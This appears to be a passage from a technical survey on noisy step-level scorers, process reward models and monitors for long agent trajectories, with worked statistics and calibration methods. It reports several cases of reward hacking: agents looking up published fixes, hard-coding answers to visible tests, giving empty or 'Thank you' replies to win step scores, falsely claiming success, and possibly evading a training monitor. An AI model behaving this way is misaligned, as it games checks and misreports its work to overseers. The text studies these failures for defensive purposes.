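| Question about the step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it for? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
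| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average | 82.0 | 95.4 |

The judge did much better on whole tasks. Its estimate of the share of completed subgoals differed from the human figure by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for the second person. The judge did better mostly because of how the step labels are combined. A subgoal counts as complete if at least one step completes it, so the estimate depends on the completion labels, which the judge mostly gets right, and not on the progress labels. If a developer instead summed the progress labels to reward an agent, every error in them would affect the reward. Good agreement on whole tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that the step scores are accurate enough for other uses.

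The judge's feasibility errors mostly consist of calling infeasible subgoals feasible. People considered the subgoal infeasible at 15.3% of steps, but the judge did so at only 5.1%. At these rates, the judge would call the subgoal feasible at about 20 more steps than people would over a 200-step trajectory. Reasoning made this worse, since the same model without reasoning considered the subgoal infeasible at 9.7% of steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that these labels are partly subjective, because an option that seems to be missing may just be in an unopened menu. The second labeler also agreed less with the first on feasibility and progress than on the other questions, so some of the judge's apparent errors may be steps where the correct label is unclear.

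Even a scorer that ranks steps well can raise mostly false flags. *EngTrace* (2025) tested process reward models on solutions to engineering problems. The best model gave a randomly chosen incorrect step a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one 82.5% of the time. But in solutions with a correct final answer, three quarters of its flags were false. Such solutions contain few incorrect steps, so even a modest false-alarm rate on the many correct steps produces more false flags than true ones. No threshold made 80% of the flags correct on new solutions.

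### Why one scorer's errors go together

Each of these scorers uses one model with one set of instructions, so a blind spot can affect every step. In one kind of fault tested by Mohammadi, the agent's reply contained an invented promise in one of four wordings. The judge that checked each step caught one wording in 8 of 8 cases and the other three in only 1 of 42. Its average detection rate was 18%, but no single wording had a rate close to that. Wording accounts for about 87% of the variance in the judge's verdicts, although Mohammadi noticed the pattern only after seeing the results. If an agent repeated one of the other three promises throughout a long conversation, this judge would probably miss it nearly every time.

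Instructions can have the same effect. In another version of the test, the judge saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the final reply gave a reason to. It flagged 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all 50.

A model often repeats its error when asked again. Mohammadi also took the majority vote of three randomly varied answers from the judge. The majority vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three answers had flagged the run. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge evaluated each of ten trajectories ten times. Its verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time on whether the solution met each criterion, and 99.7% of the time on which steps were responsible. A judge this consistent will almost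 always repeat its mistakes.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a rough idea of how strongly errors can cluster. It tested a judge that marked answers against checklists totaling 130 lines. Five lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. If errors had fallen at random on lines that the judge used equally often, the five worst lines would have had about 14. These errors were on separate answers, but an agent that kept doing the same kind of thing over a trajectory would keep encountering the same weakness in the judge.

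A scorer also rereads the same history at every step. If all steps are equally long, three-quarters of what it reads at step 200 was already there at step 150. A simple model shows how much correlation this could cause. Suppose each step of the history adds an independent misunderstanding of the same typical size, and the scorer's error at any step is the sum of all misunderstandings so far. The errors at steps t and u, with t before u, then have t misunderstandings in common. Their covariance is proportional to t and their standard deviations to √t and √u, so the correlation is

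t/(√t × √u) = √(t/u)

The correlation is 0.87 for steps 150 and 200, and 0.5 for steps 50 and 200. Averaged over all pairs of steps in a long trajectory, it is about two-thirds, regardless of length. Real scorers probably depend more on recent steps and can correct earlier misunderstandings, so their correlation should be lower. But the model shows that rereading can cause correlation that persists in longer trajectories.

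The way developers label training data is a further source. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, label partial solutions to mathematics problems instead of isolated steps. A partial solution gets the label 1 if it contains an error anywhere and 0 otherwise. Writing y_t for the label after step t, this means

y_(t+1) ≥ y_t

because adding more steps can't remove an earlier error. (This version doesn't allow for solutions that correct themselves.) The labels in one solution therefore depend strongly on one another.

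Dependent labels do no harm if they are correct, but one mistake can make many of them wrong. If the first error is at step 100 and a labeller places it at step 40, the 60 labels for steps 40 to 99 are all wrong in the same direction. A scorer trained to treat every step after an error as faulty can produce the same run of errors if it wrongly detects an error at step 40.

Jia and colleagues also observed a more extreme case when they trained a scorer using only whether each final answer was right, and took the highest error probability at any step as the verdict on the solution. The scorer soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step and a trivial value at every earlier step. The last score was enough to predict the final result because the last partial solution contains all the others. Their remedy is a weighted average that favours steps with a high error probability but gives every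 step some weight.

Other developers estimate labels with *rollouts*, as Xia and colleagues did for their targets. A model continues from a given step several times, and one common rule counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels made this way, using continuations from seven models, with human labels. The two sets of labels agreed only 61% to 67% of the time.

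Many of these label errors depend on how well the model handles the whole problem, so they tend to affect many steps of the same solution. On an easy problem, the model often repairs an earlier mistake. If each continuation has a 20% chance of doing so, at least one of eight will succeed 83% of the time, and the wrong step counts as correct. On a hard problem, the model may fail even from a correct step. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail 66% of the time, and the correct step counts as wrong. Sampling more continuations makes it less likely that a correct step counts as wrong, but more likely that a repaired mistake counts as correct.

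A scorer can learn these errors from its training data. Xie and colleagues used a judge to find continuations that repaired the step being labeled, and stopped counting them as successes. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. During training, they also used the scorer's predictions to revise labels that differed strongly from them. Together, the two changes raised the scorer's average score for locating errors from 30.4 to 57.4 out of 100. But if a scorer is meant to predict the final reward, giving credit for a mistake that the agent will probably repair may not be an error.

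### Estimating the correlation from labelled steps

No published study appears to estimate ρ directly for one scorer's errors within an agent trajectory. The results above suggest that ρ is positive, but they don't show how large it is or how quickly it fades. A developer with scores and human labels for the same steps can estimate it, and data like those behind *OSWorld-Pro* would be suitable.

The calculation is short. Subtract the overall average from every step error to remove the bias. The variance of what remains is σ². Next, average the errors within each trajectory and compute the variance of these averages, V. By the earlier formula for the noise of a mean,

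V = σ²[1 + (T − 1)ρ]/T

and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (TV/σ² − 1)/(T − 1)

In the running example, trajectories have 100 steps and each step's score has an error variance of 0.01. If the errors were independent, their average over a trajectory would have a variance of 0.01/100 = 0.0001. If the measured variance were instead 0.0011, eleven times as large, then ρ would be (11 − 1)/99, or about 0.10, and averaging the 100 scores would reduce the error variance only as much as averaging about nine independent ones.

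The precision of this estimate depends mainly on the number of trajectories. If the trajectory averages are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.07 to 0.16 with 50 trajectories, and from 0.04 to 0.36 with only ten. A fixed number of labels is therefore better spread over more trajectories. Labelling ten random steps in each of 500 trajectories gives roughly half the standard error of labelling all 100 steps in each of 50. The gain for the same labelling time is smaller, because a person has to read the earlier steps before judging a later one. In *OSWorld-Pro*, labelling one task took 5 to 20 hours.

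Data from a single trajectory length can't show whether the correlation is shared by all steps or fades as steps get further apart, but repeating the calculation on the first 50 steps of the same trajectories gives some indication. With a shared correlation of 0.1, the variance of the averages would be 0.00118 over 50 steps, only slightly more than the 0.0011 over 100 steps. If the correlation fades within a few steps, the variance would be almost twice as large over 50 steps as over 100.

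The calculation has to use errors, not raw scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) similarly splits the variance in scores from two small OpenAI models that repeatedly scored answers to 29 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance, and differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for 44.7%. The paper attributes the first part to real differences in quality. But if a judge is always too generous to certain answers, that error is also included in the first part. Only a comparison with correct scores can separate the two.

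Differences in difficulty between trajectories can produce the same estimate even when the scores are correct. Suppose hard and easy trajectories are equally common, and the scorer is on average too generous by 0.032 in hard ones and too strict by 0.032 in easy ones. If the errors are independent within each kind, the variance of the trajectory averages is again about 0.0011, and the estimate of ρ is again about 0.10.

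This estimate is right for the mixed collection, because the scorer makes a shared error in each trajectory. But it doesn't apply to hard tasks alone, where the errors are independent and the bias is 0.032 higher per step. Over 100 steps, this adds 3.2 to the total in every hard trajectory, and averaging over more hard trajectories won't remove it. A developer can test whether difficulty is the cause by collecting several trajectories for each task and checking whether their average errors differ mainly between tasks or also between runs of the same task.

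An error rate that changes with position can also be mistaken for correlation. Suppose half of the 100-step samples come from the beginning of long trajectories and half from the end, and the scorer's average error is −0.032 in the early samples and +0.032 in the late ones. The result is again about 0.10, even if the errors at each position are independent. A developer can avoid this mistake by subtracting the average error at each step number instead of one overall average. This correction matters because miss rates can depend strongly on length and position.

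Errors in the human labels can make the scorer's errors look more correlated than they are. If one person labels a whole trajectory and misunderstands the task, their labels may all be wrong in the same direction, and the calculation will count these mistakes as correlated scorer errors. Having a second person independently label some of the trajectories shows how much of the estimated correlation could come from the labels.

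## Training an agent against an imperfect scorer

When developers use a scorer only to raise alarms or to choose between actions, a scoring error affects only the current task. Training on the scores also changes how the agent behaves in later tasks, and it favours behaviour that the scorer overrates. Errors that average zero on ordinary trajectories can therefore be mostly positive on the trained agent's trajectories.

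### How selection collects errors

Suppose the coding agent makes 16 equally good attempts at the date bug, each 200 steps long. A system adds up the step scores for each attempt and keeps the one with the highest total. The totals differ only because of scoring errors, so the system keeps the attempt whose errors have the highest sum.

The highest of 16 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. By the earlier variance formula, the error in a 200-step total has a standard deviation of 1.41 if step errors are independent and 6.5 if they share a correlation of 0.1. With 16 attempts, the highest total is therefore too high by about 2.5 points on average in the first case and 11.4 in the second. With 1,000 attempts, it is too high by about 4.6 and 21 points.

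These figures assume that errors are independent between attempts. Errors common to all 16 attempts, such as the constant bias, cancel when the attempts are compared, but errors that depend on how the agent behaves in each attempt do not.

Real attempts also differ in quality. Suppose their correct totals have a standard deviation of 3, and the errors are unrelated to quality. A perfect scorer would pick an attempt 5.3 points better than average. With independent step errors, the chosen attempt is 4.8 points better than average, and its score is 1.1 points too high. If each pair of step errors has a correlation of 0.1, the chosen attempt is 2.2 points better and its score is 10.4 points too high, so error makes up more than four-fifths of the apparent gain.

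Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, but random errors tend to average out over training because a judge that overrates one step by chance will probably not overrate the next similar step. An agent can only learn to exploit errors that recur when it repeats the behaviour, such as a judge consistently overrating confident explanations.

Developers often limit how far training can change the agent by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is usually β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the trained agent's probabilities differ from the original agent's. If the agent can shift probability freely between trajectories, it maximizes this objective by multiplying each trajectory's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the scorer's errors are repeatable, normally distributed with variance V, and unrelated to quality,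 this raises the average error by V/β. With β = 5, the increase is 0.4 when step errors are independent and 8.4 when they share a correlation of 0.1. At a fixed β, correlation matters even more than in the best-of-16 example because the increase depends on the variance instead of the standard deviation.

### What a low test error guarantees

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied when training the scorer to make only very small errors on test data is enough to prevent this. They measured the result by *regret*, the trained agent's shortfall in true reward, on a scale from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst.

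Their positive result is that a sufficiently small average error does guarantee low regret, provided the test data include every possible action in every state with some probability. If p is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action, regret stays below L whenever the average error is below

(1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns/range of rewards) × p × L

where γ is again the discount factor. Everything before p is at most 0.71. If the rarest combination makes up one step in a million and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.00000007. The scorer in the running example has an average error about a million times larger. A better proof couldn't relax this requirement much, because Fluri and colleagues also show that it is tight to within a factor of √2.

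A simple example proves the negative result. The steps of some bad behavior make up less than a fraction ε of the test data. The scorer gives each of these steps the highest possible reward and scores all other steps correctly. Because it errs only on these steps, its average error is less than ε times the reward range. But an agent that always behaves this way gets the highest possible reward at every step, so training can settle on the bad behavior.

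In the billing case, the bad behaviour might begin with an unusual command that disables the tests. Because the state contains the whole history, every later step also belongs to the rare set, even if its command is ordinary. Long trajectories allow bad behaviour to begin in many such ways. If there are 100 bad behaviours with no steps in common, at least one of them must make up 1% or less of any test set. With enough such behaviours, no choice of test data is safe at that level of error.

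The earlier bound of Tε on the error of a sum doesn't help here, because it requires the error at every step to be below ε, and a test usually measures only the average error.

A penalty for changing the agent reduces the problem but does not remove it. Fluri and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough test error can then ensure that the trained agent does better than the original one. But for any fixed test error, training can still produce an agent with high regret if the bad behaviour is rare enough in the data. They prove a similar result for single responses with a KL penalty, the standard set-up for training language models on human preferences.

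The penalty can become ineffective as trajectories get longer. Suppose one trajectory in a million begins with the command that disables the tests, and the scorer then gives every step a 1 instead of the usual 0.6. With β = 5 and 20 steps, the total scores differ by 8, and the trained agent uses the command in about five trajectories in a million. With 200 steps, they differ by 80, and it uses the command in about 90% of trajectories. This happens because the penalty for the unusual command applies only once, while the excess score is added at every later step.

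These worst-case results show that a bad scorer with a low test error can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas Fluri's own summary of the paper does not settle how much such cases explain the failures that developers see in practice.

### Sums and minimums as training rewards

The way training combines step scores can cause problems even when most of the scores are reasonable. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used rewards from a process reward model to train models to solve mathematics problems. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores.

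In one example, the model gives a wrong answer in nine steps. It spends the first three thinking about how to approach the problem, and the scorer rates these highly. The other six work through the solution and include several mistakes, which get negative scores. The summed credit is +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 for the three thinking steps and negative for all six solution steps, even the correct ones. Training therefore made the model more likely to think about a problem and less likely to solve it.

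Errors in the step scores didn't necessarily cause this, since the thinking steps may have deserved good scores. But summing the scores lets an agent make up for a failed solution with enough highly rated steps of another kind, and longer trajectories have room for more of them.

Cheng and colleagues propose an alternative, PURE, that bases credit on the lowest score. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero. For scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the credits are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that gives low scores much more weight. By the earlier bounds, step errors of at most ε can raise the minimum by at most ε, compared with Tε for a sum of T scores.

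With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. With minimum-based credit, it reached 49.3%, about the same as a model trained only on whether the final answer was correct (48.3%). When Cheng and colleagues combined minimum-based credit with answer checks for a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3%, but nearly all of that gain came from one test. On the other four, the combination averaged about 46% and the other two versions about 45%. Two other base models also did best with the combination, which beat the better of the other two versions by 2 to 3 points.

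Minimum-based credit delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When the model was trained on step scores alone, its share of correct answers fell sharply after 270 updates while the scores kept rising. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step without access to any that follow, so a harmless opening gets a high score. If that opening is the whole reply, its score is also the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied only on the scorer.

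Answer checks help, but they can also make errors. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. The answer checker then began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions, which the scorer also failed to penalise. Training collapsed within five updates.

These were short mathematics solutions. The range of a sum grows with the number of steps, so the problem with summed credit should get worse at 200 steps. Taking the minimum instead avoids this, but it still penalises mistakes the agent has repaired.

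### Does adding future scores smooth out noise?

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) defend summing future scores. Their method makes several attempts at a problem and uses an answer check when some succeed and others fail, but a process reward model when all fail. In the second case, each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the average credit across the group. They argue that later scores provide extra evidence about whether a step was useful, so summing them smooths out noise in individual scores.

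Summing scores over the trajectory averages out only the independent part of the noise. Suppose a good first step raises the correct score of all 200 steps by 0.05, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first step's own score then changes by half the noise. If the errors are independent, the sum changes by 10 against noise of 1.41, a ratio of 7.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the noise in the sum is 6.5 and the ratio is only 1.5. A longer trajectory would barely help, because the shared error grows as fast as the change in the sum, which keeps the ratio below 1.6.

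The argument also assumes that good steps improve later ones. If the first step deserves an extra 0.05 but has no effect on what follows, the sum changes by only 0.05. The 199 later scores then add noise but no evidence about the first step, so summing makes its credit less accurate.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that their comparison removes any constant added to every future sum in the group. The proof doesn't cover a constant bias in the step scores, which adds more to sums over more steps. Such a bias still favours longer attempts, as it does with any sum. Here it also favours early steps, because a bias of 0.01 adds 2.0 to the first future sum of a 200-step attempt but only 0.01 to the last.

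Experiments by Agrawal and colleagues suggest that future sums help. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.8% on six mathematics tests with the full method and 25.3% without future sums. Without the rule that gives the answer check priority, it averaged 21.7%, so this rule made the larger difference. The experiments can't show whether future sums helped by reducing noise or by giving early steps credit for their consequences. They acknowledge that systematic errors in the scorer can still affect training when every attempt fails, and that the method hasn't been tested on long agent tasks.

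They also measured selected errors fairly directly with a second scorer. When they trained a model on the product of its step scores, its solutions averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from the second scorer. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 from the training scorer and 0.14 from the second. Both models found the right answer to these problems less than 2% of the time, so the product-trained model's much higher score from its own scorer didn't reflect better results. This check works only if the two scorers don't share blind spots.

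### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by their effect on how fast the true reward rises during training.

Training pulls the agent towards an output with a strength that depends on the output's probability and on how far its reward exceeds the current average. In the simplest case, the strength is the product of the two. An error on an output whose assigned reward is below the average is therefore usually benign, because the agent moves away from that output anyway. (An exception is when the output is in fact the best one.)

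An error can even help training when it keeps the agent from settling for a mediocre result. Suppose an agent produces a partial fix worth 0.5 in 60% of attempts, a complete fix worth 1 in 1%, and a useless change worth 0 in the rest. The average reward is 0.31. The initial pull towards each kind of fix is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.6 × 0.19 = 0.114 for the partial fix and only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.007 for the complete one. If the scorer wrongly gives the partial fix 0, the average falls to 0.01, and training pushes the agent away from the partial fix and towards the complete one. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time, so a scorer that makes this error can be better for training than a perfect one.

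Shang and colleagues also classify errors on very improbable outputs as benign. Fluri and colleagues find the danger in rare behaviour because they assume that training continues until the agent is optimal for the learned reward. The guarantee from Shang and colleagues covers only a limited period of training. The probability that counts as low enough shrinks exponentially as that period gets longer, so an error that is harmless early in training can become harmful later. In one simple case, doubling the training time lowers the allowed probability from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2 billion.

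The theory covers a single prompt, a simple kind of model and exact updates, with a scorer that rates whole outputs instead of steps. For long trajectories, it mainly suggests that the scorer's average error per step doesn't determine how training will turn out. Shang and colleagues developed measures of scorer quality that account for how harmful each error is. These measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the predictions could still be weak.

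### Are step scores needed at all?

Given the problems with step scores, a developer could instead collect only the total reward of each trajectory. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps, T.

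Their method looks for step scores whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. Individual scores can be wrong as long as their errors cancel in the sum. For any new way of behaving, the error in the predicted average total is at most a constant times

T^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ)/n)

where n is the number of trajectories, M is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures how much more often the new agent reaches any state and action than the agent that produced the data. The result assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right.

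The "polynomial factors" can be large. To keep the bound the same when trajectories become ten times as long, a developer needs 1,000 times as many trajectories. True totals lie between 0 and 1 here, so a bound above 1 is useless. If C, the logarithm and the constant were all 1, the bound would fall below 1 only with more than 8,000 trajectories of 20 steps, or 8 million of 200 steps. These numbers are upper limits, and the real requirement may be much smaller. The theorem does not show whether step labels could reduce the number of trajectories by a factor of ten or a thousand.

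A second problem is that C can be very large. The proof compares how often the two agents reach individual states, which is an advance because comparing how often they produce complete trajectories can give exponentially larger numbers. But when an agent's state contains its whole history, the last state and action identify the complete trajectory, so both comparisons give the same number. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 200 particular actions in a trajectory, C is at least 2^200, or about 10^60. Step labels would have the same problem, so totals may still be not much worse than step labels, but neither kind of data then gives a useful guarantee.

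Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that when developers derive step scores from final results, a step's *advantage*, the change it makes to the expected final reward, can serve as an ideal step reward. Using the expected final reward itself as the step reward can lead to worse behaviour. This agrees with the earlier example of an agent that earns more by waiting at 90% progress than by finishing the task.

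Estimating either quantity is hard for long coding tasks. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes repeatedly running the agent to the end from each step as impractical. It also reports that learned scorers of unfinished trajectories can be sensitive to changes in the agent or the software that runs it. This sensitivity complicates training, because training changes the agent.

### Reward hacking in long coding tasks

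*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence from agent training. The team trained a coding agent to repair real software projects and rewarded it when its repairs passed the tests. In some trajectories, the agent looked up the published solution. These made up 4.3% of trajectories in one analysis, but they passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Training on test results alone therefore tends to make such lookups more common.

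The team then added a monitor that reads the full trajectory and reduces the reward for suspicious ways of obtaining information. After each stage of training, another model searched a sample of trajectories for new tricks, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems.

| Share of trajectories | Without monitor | With monitor |
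|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Pass the tests, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All that pass the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor scores almost 8 points higher on the tests, but its share of unflagged successes fell sharply late in training. However, the flagging figures come from the same monitor that was used in training, so the 0.6% includes only tricks that this monitor can detect. The agent trained with the monitor may have learned to avoid detection in some cases. Finding out would require an independent check of the unflagged successes.

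Learned judges had a different weakness in the team's web-design experiments. When a judge rated pages from their code and screenshots, the agent wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. With a judge that also rated recordings of a program clicking through the page, code length stayed stable and the final scores were higher.

*The Verification Horizon* uses one agent to score complete programs that another agent writes from a description. Many of the scorer's mistakes made it overrate programs. It accepted plausible code without running it, repaired bugs before rating the program, or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks in which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but the average gap between its pick's test score and the best available score stayed at about 0.09. If the scorer is more lenient toward some ways of writing code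 than others, training could reward the coding agent for code that only looks finished.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined how the problem changes with task size. Agents built 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could repeatedly run visible tests of single features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some programs over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size.

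More attempts to improve a program did not reliably close the gap, and in the worst runs they often widened it. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply stored the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an honest agent could also build features that work separately and fail together. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The agents were searching for programs that pass a fixed set of tests, not training on a learned scorer, so the results can't show how quickly a scorer's errors grow with length. They do show that a nearly perfect score on the visible tests can be very weak evidence that a large program works.

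## Guarantees for whole trajectories

The same per-step false-alarm rate can produce a false alarm in 10% or 87% of acceptable trajectories, depending on how the errors are correlated. A developer would therefore rather directly limit the share of acceptable trajectories with a false alarm, for instance to 5%, without needing to know the correlation.

Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of steps, T, keeps the chance of any false alarm in a trajectory at or below 5%, because that chance is at most the sum of the step rates. For 200 steps, each step may then have a false-alarm rate of only 0.025%, which requires a higher threshold and causes more misses. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold has to rise from 0.233 to 0.348. The monitor then misses 68% of unacceptable steps whose correct score is 0.3, up from 25%.

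If the errors are independent, a threshold on single scores can do little better than dividing by T. But if the same error affects every step, a threshold of 0.164 keeps false alarms to 5% of trajectories, with a miss rate of only 9%. Dividing by T therefore makes the threshold most unnecessarily strict when errors are strongly correlated.

### The highest score in each trajectory

A developer can find the right threshold without estimating the correlation. Suppose the developer has 99 acceptable trajectories of its coding agent. It runs the monitor on all of them and records the highest suspicion score in each. It then sets the threshold at the 95th lowest of these 99 scores.

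A new acceptable trajectory sets off the alarm only if its maximum is above the threshold. If it comes from the same source as the other 99, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This limit holds however the errors within a trajectory are correlated, because each trajectory contributes only one number. The threshold itself will be near 0.35 if the errors are independent and near 0.16 if they are fully shared.

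The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin so that the false-alarm rate stays below the limit with a chosen confidence. With 200 acceptable trajectories, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the threshold becomes the fifth-highest maximum instead of the tenth-highest. At these settings the method needs at least 59 acceptable trajectories, because with fewer, the chance that even the highest maximum is too low exceeds 5%. At the same confidence, a 1% limit needs 299 trajectories, and a 0.1% limit needs almost 3,000.

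Even when a scorer's probabilities are accurate, stopping trajectories that score below a threshold can still stop many that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example. Suppose a scorer correctly gives 9,900 of 10,000 trajectories a 0.5% chance of success and the other 100 a 50% chance. About 50 trajectories in each group would succeed, so stopping every trajectory with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the successful ones.

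Calibration on maxima replaces an assumption about steps with the assumption that trajectories are independent or at least interchangeable. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks provide less information than 200 unrelated trajectories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulates the effect of ignoring a similar dependence, using eight equally good agents and 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between agents in 19% of simulations, compared with 3.5% when the analysis accounted for similarities between tasks from the same repository.

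Calibration trajectories also have to match deployment trajectories in length, since longer trajectories tend to have higher maximum scores. If errors are independent and the company calibrates a 5% limit on 20-step trajectories, about 40% of acceptable 200-step trajectories will set off the alarm. The limit is also only an average across the whole mix of projects. If a tenth of projects involve a temporary folder that causes monitor errors, a 5% limit allows false alarms in up to half of those projects.

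The same calibration works for any number that a monitor updates as it goes. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used it with a running total, for an agent that operates desktop software. The agent solved 290 of 361 tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures it finished by claiming success, so its own reports were of little use as a warning. The monitor doesn't use a language model. At each step it combines six signals, including the amount of text the agent writes, phrases that suggest a change of plan and unexpected changes on the screen, into a suspicion score S_t. It then updates

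W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + S_t − 0.5)

and raises the alarm when W_t reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Kumar and colleagues started high and moved down. They stopped when a statistical test could no longer show, at 95% confidence, that at most the allowed share of successful runs would set off the alarm. A run sets it off exactly when its highest W_t reaches the threshold, so this is again calibration on maxima.

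They repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the successful runs and measured false alarms on runs not used for fitting or calibration. The table compares the results with two simple alarms, one based on the amount of text the agent had written and one on the number of steps.

| False-alarm limit | CURA, false alarms | CURA, failures detected | Text alarm, failures detected | Step alarm, failures detected |
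|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

At the 10% limit, the false-alarm rate exceeded 10% in only 4.5% of the splits, as the theory predicts. The detection rates are less impressive, because an alarm that simply goes off at step 40 catches a third of the failures. It can do this because failed runs were on average 2.4 times as long as successful ones. When all three alarms are calibrated and tested on the same runs, CURA catches 30 of the 71 failures at the 10% limit, and the two simple alarms catch 24 each.

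The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Stopping every flagged run at a 10% false-alarm rate would have lowered the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%. Kumar and colleagues also reran 46 successful runs that the 20% threshold had flagged, letting a stronger model step in at each alarm, and 38 of them succeeded again.

### Betting tests

A *betting test* needs no calibration trajectories if the developer knows how likely each flag is. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of acceptable steps, and the developer expects it to flag half the steps of a misbehaving agent. The test starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/0.1 = 5 after a flag and by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 after a step without one. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

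For an acceptable trajectory, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1

so each step is a fair bet against the agent, which neither gains nor loses on average. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. The limit holds for any number of steps, so the developer can check after every step and doesn't need to know T in advance.

The proof uses a gambler who stops when the evidence reaches 20 or the trajectory ends, whichever comes first. Because every bet is fair, the average evidence at the stopping point is still 1. If the alarm goes off with probability p, the evidence is at least 20 in those cases and never negative in the others, so the average is at least 20p. Therefore p can't exceed 1/20. In this example the true rate is about 3% when flags are independent, because the evidence usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on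 it.

Two flags at the start are enough for an alarm, since 5 × 5 = 25 exceeds the threshold of 20. Later in a long trajectory, an alarm takes far more flags because the evidence shrinks during acceptable steps, typically to about 10^−24 after 150 of them. If the agent then starts to misbehave and the monitor flags half its steps, the test needs about 110 further steps to reach 20. CURA's running total avoids this problem because it can't fall below zero. But with that floor, the total no longer corresponds to a series of fair bets, so its threshold has to come from calibration.

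### When the bets are not fair

Now suppose the monitor flags every step in 10% of acceptable trajectories and no steps in the others. The flag rate at each step is still 10%, but every flagged trajectory gets a second flag, which raises the evidence to 25. The test therefore raises a false alarm in 10% of acceptable trajectories, twice its limit.

Only the first bet was fair. After one flag, the next is certain, so the second bet's average multiplier is 5 instead of 1. Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything seen so far, much as the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires each error to average zero given the past.

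Dependence is allowed if the bets take it into account. After each score, the test can multiply the evidence by

(chance of this score in a failing trajectory, given the earlier scores) / (chance of this score in a successful trajectory, given the earlier scores)

This averages exactly 1 at every step in a successful trajectory, which plays the role of an acceptable one here, no matter how the scores are related. Sadhuka and colleagues also show that, if the chances are known, no other valid betting test builds up evidence against failing trajectories faster on a logarithmic scale.

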